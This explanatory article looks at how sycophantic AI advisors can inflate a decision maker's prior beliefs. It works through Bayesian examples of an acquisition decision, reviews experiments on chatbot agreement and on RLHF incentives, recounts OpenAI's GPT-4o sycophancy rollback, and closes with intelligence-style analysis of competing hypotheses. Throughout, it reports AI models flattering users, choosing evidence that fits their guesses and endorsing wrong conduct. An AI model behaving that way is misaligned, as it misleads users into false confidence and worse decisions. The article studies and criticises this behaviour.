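# How AI advisors can counter a decision maker's prior beliefs instead of reinforcing them

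## What does it mean for an AI advisor to amplify or counter a prior?

People now ask AI language models such as ChatGPT about decisions they once took to colleagues or consultants, and they often already favour an answer. Suppose a manager wants her company to buy a smaller competitor. She has met the founders and likes the product, and she thinks the purchase has a 70% chance of paying off. Before writing to her board, she describes the deal to a model and asks for its opinion.

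The 70% is her prior, meaning what she believes, and how strongly, before taking advice. An advisor amplifies the prior if it leaves her surer than the evidence justifies. It counters the prior by preventing that, which does not always require disagreeing with her. If the competitor's accounts are sound and the price is low, the best advice is to buy, and she should come away more confident than before.

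Overconfidence of this kind can start with the manager or with the model. The manager may have confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, read or weigh evidence in favour of what one already believes. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite people who search the web for "caffeine health risks" when a neutral query would be "caffeine health effects". The results match the slant of the query, and people neither notice nor correct for it. The manager does the same if she asks the model only for the benefits of the deal. Sycophancy is a fault in the model, a tendency to side with the user more than the evidence warrants. Batista and Griffiths prove that it can mislead even a perfectly rational user with no confirmation bias. If the advisor picks examples to fit her hypothesis and she takes them for a fair sample, she grows steadily more confident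 in whatever she proposed.

Researchers use the word sycophancy loosely. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found the word applied to agreement with false claims, flattery and softened criticism. Of the 106 experts surveyed, 94.3% thought sycophancy was a significant problem in current systems, but the experts disagreed about which behaviours qualify. The choice of definition can reverse a result. SycEval, which tests whether models give way when a user disputes a fact, ranked Google's Gemini the most sycophantic model it covered, while ELEPHANT, which tests validation and framing in personal advice, ranked Gemini the least. For a decision like the manager's, the useful definition is in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026), which counts only inappropriate agreement, where the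 model endorses a claim it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. Under this definition, an advisor that agrees with a manager about a good acquisition is not being sycophantic.

Advice is independent when its content does not depend on which answer the user favours. In Batista and Griffiths's formal version, an unbiased chatbot ignores the user's hypothesis and draws its evidence from the process that generates the facts. The manager could check for this by giving the model the same facts in a new conversation but saying that she opposes the purchase. If the assessment changes, her preference partly shaped it.

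A decision maker's opinion can carry information. A manager with twenty years in the industry may have good reasons for her 70% that she never wrote down. *BASIL* (2025), a method for measuring sycophancy, and *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) both treat the user's belief as possible evidence. But an advisor speaking to her still does better to leave her opinion out of its verdict, because her 70% already reflects her experience, and a verdict based partly on her opinion would lead her to count that experience twice.

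### Why models tend to agree

Developers train most assistants partly on human ratings, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the assistant so that the reward model scores its answers highly. The assistant therefore learns to give answers that raters like, whether their reasons are good or bad.

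*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined whether raters prefer answers that agree with the user. The study used 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset of the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 labeled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model then predicted the raters' choices from those labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also rewarded truthfulness.

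A modest taste can still grow in training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that when training pressure is light the change in how often a model endorses a user's false belief is approximately

β × p × (1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting),

where p is the share of answers that endorsed the belief before this training and β is the strength of the pressure. Take a model that agrees with a mistaken user half the time. With β at 1 and a reward gap of 0.2, its rate of agreement rises by about five points. A model that agreed only 1% of the time would barely move, because there is almost no agreement for the reward to select. Under heavier pressure the approximation fails, and a few agreeable answers with very high rewards can dominate the outcome.

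*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) describes a human version of this. It shows that employees have a reason to conform to a supervisor's opinion when the firm rewards them by subjective evaluation. The Overcoming Bias post *Why Yes Men* explains the model with a boss who asks an employee to estimate a quantity whose true value nobody will ever learn. The boss can judge the estimate only by its distance from the boss's own, so the employee does better by studying the boss than by studying the problem. A rater who cannot check an answer is in much the same position as the boss. In this model the boss should conceal an opinion for as long as possible, whereas people consulting a chatbot tend to put theirs in the prompt. *Yes-Men in Tournaments* (Nyman and Cummins) studies employees who compete for promotion through investment decisions, and finds excessive agreement when the supervisor's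 prior is strong and little information arrives afterwards. An acquisition whose results take years to appear fits that description fairly well.

How much the ratings contribute to making models too agreeable is less clear than it seemed in 2023. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded answers from three preference datasets, including the Anthropic collection that Sharma and colleagues had used. In that collection, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between models, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which drew raters from five countries. It was often largest where agreement was appropriate, but in Chatbot Arena it reached a worrying 23.4 points on moral and interpersonal claims that the graders judged invalid. The study audited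 ratings without training models on them, and under the formula above, small gaps can matter. Its result therefore weakens the case that ratings make models too agreeable but doesn't rule it out.

Developers increasingly have a model rate answers against written criteria, and those criteria can add to the pressure to agree. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write criteria for "social harmony", the criteria rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small Llama model on criteria that emphasised each of 20 such values, and separately on criteria that suppressed them. The model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases when the values were emphasised and 36.9% when they were suppressed. The researchers had picked these 20 values as likely to cause trouble. Randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement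 in some cases and reduced it in others.

Telling a model about the user can also increase inappropriate agreement. Across 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by seven points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately more often with writers who seemed closed to disagreement (34.2% of messages) than with those who seemed open to it (14.0%). The test messages were written to provoke agreement, so these rates do not describe ordinary use.

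OpenAI had this problem with an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which it finished rolling out on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing on 28 April. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the update "overly flattering or agreeable" and attributed this to too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version. None of the pre-launch evaluations tracked sycophancy, and the trial's measures included the same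 thumbs-up ratings that had contributed to the sycophancy.

### What an advisor's answer is worth

If the manager suspects that her advisor is agreeable, she might ignore it or give its answers less weight. How much weight an answer deserves depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the answer is if her hypothesis is true than if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, her new odds are her prior odds multiplied by this ratio.

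Her 70% confidence that the deal is good equals odds of 7 to 3. An independent advisor that is right 75% of the time on good and bad deals alike says yes to 75% of the good ones and 25% of the bad ones, so its yes has a likelihood ratio of 3. A yes raises her odds to 21 to 3, and she should then be 87.5% sure. A no has a likelihood ratio of one third, so it lowers her original odds to 7 to 9, or about 44%.

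Now suppose that half the time, at random, the advisor ignores the evidence and says yes because she hopes for yes. The rest of the time it behaves like the independent advisor. It says yes to 87.5% of good deals (the 50% it approves regardless of the evidence, plus three quarters of the rest) and to 62.5% of bad ones. A yes is therefore only 1.4 times as likely for a good deal as for a bad one, and should raise her estimate that the deal is good to about 77%. A no can only come from the evidence, so it should still lower her estimate to 44%.

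The same reasoning applies in reverse to an advisor that opposes her prior. If it contradicts her half the time without looking at the evidence, its no should lower her belief only to 62.5%, but its rare yes should raise her belief as much as a yes from an independent advisor.

| Advisor | Her belief after a yes | Her belief after a no |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, right 75% of the time | 87.5% | 44% |
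| Agrees blindly half the time | 77% | 44% |
| Always agrees | 70% | never occurs |
| Opposes blindly half the time | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Always opposes | never occurs | 70% |

If a decision maker knows that an advisor always agrees with her, or always opposes her, its verdict gives her no information. She could have predicted the verdict whatever the facts were, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and if she was 70% confident before, she should stay at 70%. A verdict is informative to the extent that it would have been different had the facts been different. An advisor that always objects may still mention a fact she had missed, and she should give weight to that fact but not to the verdict.

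Some biased advisors are more useful than the table suggests. In *When biased advice is a good thing*, a study of foreign policy decisions, Myers (1998) argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased advisor gives a warning that a neutral one cannot. The argument holds for an advisor who leans towards yes but says no when the evidence against is strong. Suppose this advisor has two independent indications of the deal's quality, each right 75% of the time, and says no only when both are bad. That no has a likelihood ratio of one ninth, so it should lower the manager's estimate that the deal is good from 70% to about 21%. The manager cannot tell from a single answer whether a chatbot's tendency to agree is like this advisor's or like the coin toss.

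All these figures assume that she knows what kind of advisor she has. An advisor that always agrees gives her no information, but if she mistakes it for an independent one, its first yes raises her confidence from 70% to 87.5%. If she asks twice more in different words and counts each yes as new evidence, her confidence rises to 98.4%.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated longer conversations of this sort. Their chatbot panders with a fixed probability and otherwise reports a random true fact. From measurements made in 2025, they roughly estimate that probability at 50% to 70% for leading models. A simulated user who trusts the chatbot starts undecided and updates rationally for 100 rounds. Even when the chatbot pandered in only 10% of rounds, users became 99% sure of a falsehood significantly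 more often than with an impartial chatbot. When it pandered in every round, half of them did. Restricting the chatbot to true statements lowered the rate but did not eliminate the danger, because it could still choose which truths to mention. Telling users that it might pander also helped only partly. A pandering advisor cannot mislead well-informed users on average, but it can still lead more of them to cross the threshold at which they act. The manager who asks a model to cite its sources, or reminds herself that it flatters, reduces her risk by an unknown amount.

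### Less agreement, less bias and better decisions

People trying to fix sycophantic advice may want a model that agrees less, a user who reasons with less bias, or better decisions. Progress on one of these goals doesn't always bring progress on the others. The acquisition example shows this if we suppose that buying a bad company and passing up a good one are equally costly, so the manager should buy whenever she is more than 50% sure the company is good.

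With no advice, she buys and is right 70% of the time. If she follows the independent advisor, she is right 75% of the time. The advisor who agrees blindly half the time still helps a little, provided she discounts its advice correctly. She then buys on a yes, declines on a no, and is right 72.5% of the time. If the advisor instead always opposes her and she mistakes it for an independent one, each no lowers her confidence in the deal to 44%, so she declines every deal and is right 30% of the time. A crude test of sycophancy would still give this advisor a perfect score because it never agrees with her. An advisor who always agreed would have left her overconfident but right 70% of the time.

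Removing a user's bias does not guarantee better decisions. A manager who learns to give no weight to an advisor that always agrees with her has corrected her reasoning, but she still buys the same companies. Decisions can also improve while the bias stays. Suppose she has an independent advisor who is right 90% of the time, but she treats its "no" as one third as strong as it is. After a "no", she is 44% confident that the deal is good when she should be near 21%. She still declines the deal, and her decisions are right 90% of the time.

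The three aims also need different evidence. A researcher can measure agreement from a model's text alone, but measuring bias requires recording people's beliefs before and after the advice. Judging decisions also requires knowing the right answer, and the outcome of a single real acquisition may take years to emerge and may depend a good deal on luck.

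## Does agreeable AI advice push people further the way they already lean?

Agreeable advice can push people further the way they already lean, but ordinary chatbots do this less reliably than most researchers expected. When experimenters had chatbots validate users or show them only examples that fit their guesses, people became more confident but got no closer to the truth. In the broadest study of actual choices, however, a few minutes with an ordinary, measurably agreeable chatbot weakened people's initial leanings.

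### Examples that fit the user's guess

The proof by Batista and Griffiths that sycophancy can mislead even a rational user starts from a user with some evidence, d₀, which supports several hypotheses to different degrees. Her belief in each hypothesis h is p(h | d₀). She names one of them, h*, to a chatbot, with a probability equal to her belief in it. The chatbot replies with a new example, d₁, and she updates by Bayes' rule, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

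p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

With an unbiased chatbot, the hypothesis that best predicts the examples becomes more probable relative to the others over many rounds. If one of her hypotheses is true, her belief in it approaches 100%. A sycophantic chatbot draws its examples from p(d | h*), so it shows her what she would expect to see if h*, the hypothesis she named, were true. Batista and Griffiths average her new belief over every hypothesis she might name and every example she might receive, and get p(h | d₀), the belief she started with. This happens because she names hypotheses in proportion to her beliefs, so the chatbot produces each example exactly as often as she already expected to see it.

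In a hypothetical case, 100 users are each 70% sure of hypothesis A and 30% sure of its only rival, B. One type of example is three times as likely under A, and another is three times as likely under B. Seventy users name A to an agreeable chatbot and thirty name B. After one reply, 60 users have seen an example favouring A and are 87.5% sure of A, while the other 40 have dropped to about 44%. Average confidence in A is still 70%. But if all the users keep asking about the hypothesis they first named, about 70 end up certain of A and 30 certain of B, whichever is true, whereas an unbiased chatbot would have led all 100 to the truth.

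The average stays at 70% only because 30 users ask about the hypothesis they think less likely. If everyone asked about the one they think more likely, average belief in A would rise to about 77% after one example and keep rising. A manager who consults a chatbot about a deal she hopes to make is closer to this second case. The proof also depends on users treating the chatbot's examples as a fair sample.

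Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people with a variant of psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. A chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then showed them two more sequences, one at a time, and they guessed and rated again after each. The true rule was that all three numbers are even. The first sequence suggests narrower rules, such as "even numbers going up by two", and any sequence that fits a narrower rule like this also fits the true one.

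| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random, from a list of even-number sequences | 29.5% |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| As it liked, while enthusiastically validating the participant | 11.8% |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| As it liked, with no special instructions | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot in the last row did about as badly as the one instructed to confirm every guess. Confidence rose by 5.4 points with the ordinary chatbot and 9.5 with confirming sequences. It fell by 20.6 points with contradicting sequences and 56.8 with random ones. Since most guesses were wrong, losing confidence was usually the right response.

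Random sequences helped about twice as many people as sequences chosen to contradict their guesses. With roughly 100 people in each group, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller gap between contradicting and confirming sequences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.143). A contradicting chatbot still bases its sequences on the user's guess. If she guesses that the numbers go up by two, it might offer 2-8-14, which eliminates her guess but is consistent with "increasing even numbers" and "even numbers in equal steps". A random sequence such as 40-6-18 would eliminate all three. Independent advice beat opposing advice in this experiment, but the researchers knew the rule and could draw a fair sample from it, an advantage that real advisors lack.

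Final confidence ratings are missing for 16.1% of the people who received random sequences but only 1.8% of those who received confirming ones. This uneven dropout probably does not explain the result, because the average fall in confidence with random sequences would still have been about 48 points if every missing person's confidence had stayed the same. A more serious limit is that everyone in the study used a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether the ordinary chatbot left people worse off than they would have been alone.

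### Personal conflicts and political opinions

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had voted that every writer was in the wrong, but the models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases.

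The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict of this kind and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model in an eight-turn live chat. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the endorsing model felt about one point more "in the right" than those who talked to the disapproving one, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The differences were larger for imagined conflicts, reaching two points for feeling in the right and nearly one and a half for willingness to make amends. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after disapproving replies, compared with 50% after endorsing ones.

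The advisor's stance clearly mattered, but the design cannot show whether the one-point difference arose because endorsement raised people's sense of being right, because disapproval lowered it, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that participants often read neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, nobody knew who had really been at fault, so some of the contrition may have come from over-correction, which means resisting or contradicting a user who is right.

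*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) had a better baseline. In its first experiment, as described by Hedrih (2026) in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the chatbot to validate one group's views on gun control and to question another's. A third group discussed gun control with the ordinary chatbot, and a control group chatted about owning cats and dogs.

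Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that a validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. A questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, an ordinary chatbot did not significantly increase extremity. These are small changes after one short conversation, and a less extreme attitude is not necessarily more accurate.

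The third experiment, with 1,183 people and three models, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots gave facts for or against the participant's view, while others validated or disagreed without giving facts. Among people who received facts, those with the agreeable chatbot ended up with more extreme views than those with the disagreeable one. Without facts, Iyer reports, the two kinds of chatbot did not differ in how extreme they left people's views. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This result fits Batista and Griffiths's account, in which the harm comes from the selection of evidence and would occur even without compliments.

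### Choices that moved closer together

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) measured choices instead of opinions. Their 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, most with real money at stake, such as whether to share $3 with a stranger, how to divide $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, or how much tax someone owed. Participants first stated which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide immediately without a chatbot, to chat first with an ordinary version of GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, or to chat first with a version given an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning. Conversations lasted about three minutes.

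The ordinary chatbot favoured the side the user already leaned towards. The researchers listed arguments for and against each choice and had another model record which ones came up. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning, and 62% of the arguments in an average conversation were on the user's side.

Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether this pushed people further the way they leaned by comparing the average choices of people with opposite leanings. If it did, someone inclined to give the stranger a lot should give more after a chat, and someone inclined to give little should give less. Without a chatbot, the gap between the two groups was 1.03 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely choices normally vary in each task. After a chat with the ordinary chatbot, people leaning towards the higher option chose 0.11 lower on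 average, and people leaning towards the lower option chose 0.10 higher. The gap shrank by 0.22, or about a fifth.

One participant was deciding how much of $3 to put into a fund that would grow by a fifth and then be split equally between the participant and two strangers, and was leaning towards contributing little. The chatbot sympathised but also calculated that each dollar would return 40 cents to the giver while the group gained overall. It later suggested a moderate contribution, and the participant gave $1.61. Another participant with the same leaning talked to the more sycophantic version, which praised the decision to be careful, and gave nothing. These are only two illustrative conversations from about 10,000, but they show how an advisor can sympathise with users and still tell them something that counts against their plan.

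The estimates pointed towards convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks. Only one task, pricing two bags of coffee, showed even marginally significant divergence, and one such result among 30 tasks could easily be due to chance. The results did not differ significantly between moral tasks and other tasks, or between subjective tasks and those with a correct answer.

Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3% had expected the chatbot to push the groups apart, and only 10.0% had expected convergence at least as large as the experiment found. They answered questions about sycophancy first, which may have encouraged pessimistic predictions.

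Making the chatbot more sycophantic raised the share of arguments on the user's side to 77% and removed most of the benefit. The remaining convergence, 0.03 standard deviations, was indistinguishable from zero. So sycophancy pushed people towards their initial leaning, but even the more sycophantic chatbot did not leave them further apart than people who had talked to no chatbot.

The size of the convergence depends somewhat on the measure. Three tasks offered only two options, so random switching tends to narrow the gap between the groups. When the researchers replaced choices in those tasks with participants' certainty about the better option, the overall convergence fell to 0.13 standard deviations. Convergence alone doesn't show that decisions improved, since a chatbot could draw everyone towards the same mistake, but in tasks with a correct answer, participants who consulted the ordinary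 chatbot made errors that were 0.12 standard deviations smaller. They also became more confident in their decisions, including in tasks with no correct answer, where there is no way to tell whether the extra confidence was justified.

### Why the chatbot moderated people's choices

Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot moderated choices mainly by giving people information. Convergence was greater when conversations contained more objective facts and, in tasks with a correct answer, when the chatbot mentioned a number close to that answer. Convergence was weaker when a larger share of the arguments supported the user, and that share predicted convergence better than how much the chatbot agreed with or flattered the user. These analyses were exploratory and correlational, so they only suggest that information caused the moderation.

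The researchers found little support for other explanations. Flattery did not appear to make criticism easier to accept. Opposing arguments carried no more weight than supporting ones, though they might have if users had already thought of the arguments for their own side. The number of questions the chatbot asked made no difference. Neither did the length of the chat, which counts against the idea that chatting simply gave people more time to think. But the evidence on time is weak, because every chat had to last between two and a half and four minutes, while people without a chatbot went straight to their decision. If most of the effect came from the first two minutes of reflection, comparing a three-minute chat with a four-minute one would not reveal it.

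These results are puzzling because 62% of the arguments supported the user. If supporting and opposing arguments have equal force, a user who takes them all at face value should move further in the direction she already leaned. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect chatbots to be agreeable and discount what they hear. Someone who expects about 62% of the arguments to favour her, whatever the facts, learns nothing from hearing that proportion. If 77% favour her, she takes the excess as a sign that she is right. This would explain why the more sycophantic version weakened convergence. It would also explain why participants who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less (p = 0.02), if experience had taught them what to expect. But frequent users differ in other ways too. For example, they found the conversations considerably more useful, and may have paid more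 attention.

### Demand for more agreeable models

The moderate sycophancy in this experiment would be less reassuring if companies were about to release much more sycophantic models. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including Claude Fable 5.1 and several versions of GPT-5.6. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the version with the extra instruction. They found no significant trend in sycophancy among models released since 2024.

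Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful (by 0.07 points) and less enjoyable (by 0.03 points) on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it for a later task, though this difference was only marginally significant. People were more likely to want a chatbot for complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and less likely to want one for moral decisions, where its advice might do the most harm.

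Cheng and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Their participants rated endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones, and were 13% more willing to return to the advisor that gave them. But they compared endorsement with disapproval, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared an agreeable chatbot with an even more agreeable one. Both results make sense if people like about as much agreement as current models provide. In that case companies have little commercial reason to make their models either more or less sycophantic.

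### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement about whether agreeable advice entrenches people comes from the comparison groups.

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Effect of an ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batista and Griffiths | Random examples of the true rule | Finding the rule, confidence | Fewer people found the rule |
| Cheng and colleagues | A disapproving AI | Feeling in the right, willingness to make amends | No separate test |
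| Rathje and colleagues | A chat about pets | Political attitudes | No significant rise in extremity |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chat | Choices in 30 tasks | Opposite-leaning people moved closer together |

Only the last two studies included people who received no advice on the topic, and neither found that an ordinary chatbot pushed people significantly further the way they leaned. The number puzzle is compatible with this, because an ordinary chatbot can be much worse than a fair sample of the evidence and still be better than no advice, just as the manager's half-agreeable advisor helped her a little, but less than an independent one.

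The findings also depend on which outcome a study measures. Participants in the study by Conlon and Schwardmann became more confident in their decisions even as those decisions moved away from their initial leanings. A researcher who had measured only confidence might have concluded that the chatbot was entrenching them. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked participants how sure they were that the right answer lay on the side they first favoured. By that measure, the ordinary chatbot did not widen the gap between people with opposite leanings.

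The tasks also gave the chatbots different opportunities to help. In the number puzzle, the sequences were the only new evidence, so when a chatbot chose them to fit a person's guess, nothing was left to correct it. In the economic tasks, a chatbot could explain a rule or do a calculation even while siding with the user. Participants in those tasks had also formed their leanings only minutes earlier, whereas someone defending her conduct in a real quarrel has more reason to welcome agreement. Sharing $3 with a stranger is a moral task, but it is a poor substitute for such a quarrel. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that sycophancy may have stronger effects on decisions tied to a person's identity.

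The evidence on whether people discount an AI's agreement is harder to reconcile. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that the same reply came from a person. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its endorsement influenced them just as much. Participants who thought the advisor was objective were more strongly affected. Rathje and colleagues found that people regarded validating chatbots as unbiased, so they had no reason to discount what the chatbots said. Perhaps people allow for agreeableness when they make practical choices but not when a chatbot tells them they behaved well. None of these experiments measured how agreeable users expected the chatbot to be and then varied how agreeable it was, so none tested discounting directly.

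Chatbots explicitly instructed to validate the user also had different effects in the two studies. In the political experiments, they made attitudes slightly more extreme than a chat about pets did. In the economic tasks, the more sycophantic version left choices about the same as they would have been without any chat. The topic or the wording of the instructions may explain the difference, but the studies differ in too many ways to tell.

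Short experiments may also miss effects that build up over time. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had a separate conversation of a few minutes for each decision, whereas many people return to the same chatbot for months. Researchers at Penn State found that models mirrored users' political views more when they could accurately infer those views from the conversation, so a model could be more agreeable after a long history than in a new chat. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, included a three-week study and found that sycophantic AI changed how people approached their closest relationships, but it did not examine whether people made worse decisions.

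An average can also hide a minority who are badly misled. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, only some users spiralled into false certainty. In an experiment like Conlon and Schwardmann's, a few people could move sharply towards their initial leaning with little effect on the average if most others moved modestly away from theirs.

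## What are structured analytic techniques, and how could an AI advisor use them?

Structured analytic techniques are step-by-step procedures for making an analyst's reasoning explicit and less biased. Intelligence services developed them for people in much the same position as the manager. An analyst has to judge what a foreign government intends from incomplete and sometimes deceptive evidence, often already leans towards an answer, and may wait years to find out if that answer was right. The techniques require the analyst to take steps that people tend to skip, such as listing rival explanations. An AI model could do some of that work for anyone who asks it for advice.

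### Where the techniques came from

Richards Heuer developed the best-known of these techniques, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). He spent 24 years as a CIA operations officer before turning to analytic methods in 1975, according to the CIA's *Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018)*. Between 1978 and 1986 he wrote internal articles explaining experiments in cognitive psychology to the agency's analysts. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) republished these articles as a book.

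Heuer thought that most analysts satisfice, meaning they accept the first answer that seems good enough. They pick the answer they suspect is right, check whether the evidence supports it, and stop looking if it does. This goes wrong because much of the evidence for a favourite explanation usually fits other explanations too.

Structured analytic techniques were optional for intelligence analysts for years. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) traces the move to require them to the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which reviewers blamed partly on intelligence failures. The US Congress required the techniques in a 2004 intelligence reform law, and Britain made similar reforms. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) describes 12 techniques in three groups. Diagnostic techniques expose assumptions and gaps in an argument,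 contrarian techniques challenge the current view, and imaginative techniques look for new possibilities. The primer's examples of unchallenged assumptions include that Japan would avoid all-out war in 1941 and that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes in 2003. It also warns that experienced analysts may be more prone to leave assumptions unchallenged, because their way of seeing a subject has served them well before.

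The agencies adopted the techniques much faster than they tested them. Artner, Girven and Bruce interviewed managers and analysts in 2014 for *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* and found no agency that routinely measured whether the techniques improved analysis. Advocates argued that procedures aimed at known faults in human thinking ought to help, while many analysts complained that the procedures took too long. In a small sample of finished intelligence reports, those that used a technique generally covered a wider range of outcomes. This is weak evidence that the techniques help, because analysts may save them for questions that already have many possible outcomes, and covering more outcomes does not make a forecast more accurate.

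### The steps of ACH

In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer sets out eight steps. Applied to the manager's deal, they run as follows.

1. List all the reasonable hypotheses, preferably with colleagues from different backgrounds. The manager asks why the founders are selling, and writes down that they want to retire, that they need cash, or that they expect the business to decline.
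2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each hypothesis. She includes her own assumptions, and anything she would expect to see if a hypothesis were true but does not see.
3. Draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. She takes one item of evidence at a time and marks it as consistent with, inconsistent with or irrelevant to each hypothesis.
4. Refine the table. She rewords or merges hypotheses where necessary and deletes evidence that does not help to tell them apart.
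5. Work down each column and try to disprove the hypothesis at the top. The one with the fewest inconsistencies is probably the most likely.
6. Recheck the few items that decide the result, and consider what would follow if they were wrong or someone had faked them.
7. Report how likely each hypothesis is, including the unlikely ones.
8. Name future events that would show that things are taking a different course.

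Heuer considered the third step perhaps the most important, and the furthest from how people naturally work. An analyst who takes one hypothesis at a time can find plenty of support for it, so in this step the analyst takes one item of evidence at a time and asks whether it favours any hypothesis over the others. Heuer calls this property diagnosticity, and a likelihood ratio measures it. A high temperature shows that a patient is ill but gives a doctor little help in identifying the illness. Heuer also uses the example of whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. A public statement by Saddam Hussein has no diagnostic value, because he might say the same thing whatever he planned. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents have some, because they are more likely if an attack is coming.

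The procedure also keeps analysts from dropping a hypothesis that lacks evidence but hasn't been disproved. In 1998 the US intelligence agencies reported no indication that India would soon test a nuclear weapon, and India then tested one. Heuer argues that an ACH table would have included the hypothesis that India was hiding its preparations, in which case analysts should have expected to see little evidence of them. He is judging in hindsight, but his reasoning is sound.

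### Counting evidence and weighing it

The weak point of ACH is the count in step 5. Suppose the manager has two hypotheses left. Either the founders expect the business to decline (H1), or they want to retire (H2). She estimates how likely she would be to see each of her four items of evidence under each hypothesis. She marks an item as inconsistent with a hypothesis if that likelihood is below 50%.

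| Evidence | Chance under H1 (decline) | Chance under H2 (retirement) | Mark for H1 | Mark for H2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales grew faster than the market last year | 48% | 60% | − | + |
| No senior employee left last year | 44% | 55% | − | + |
| The founders would accept shares as part of the price | 40% | 50% | − | + |
| Several large customers have not renewed their contracts | 60% | 6% | + | − |
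| Number of inconsistencies | | | 3 | 1 |

H1 has three inconsistencies and H2 has only one, so the count favours retirement. Bayes' rule gives the opposite answer. Each of the first three items is 1.25 times likelier under H2, but the lost customers are ten times likelier under H1. If she starts from even odds, and the items are independent of one another under each hypothesis, the odds on H1 become

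10 ÷ (1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25) = 5.12 to 1,

which is a probability of about 84%. Had she started out 70% sure that the founders wanted to retire, she should now be about 31% sure.

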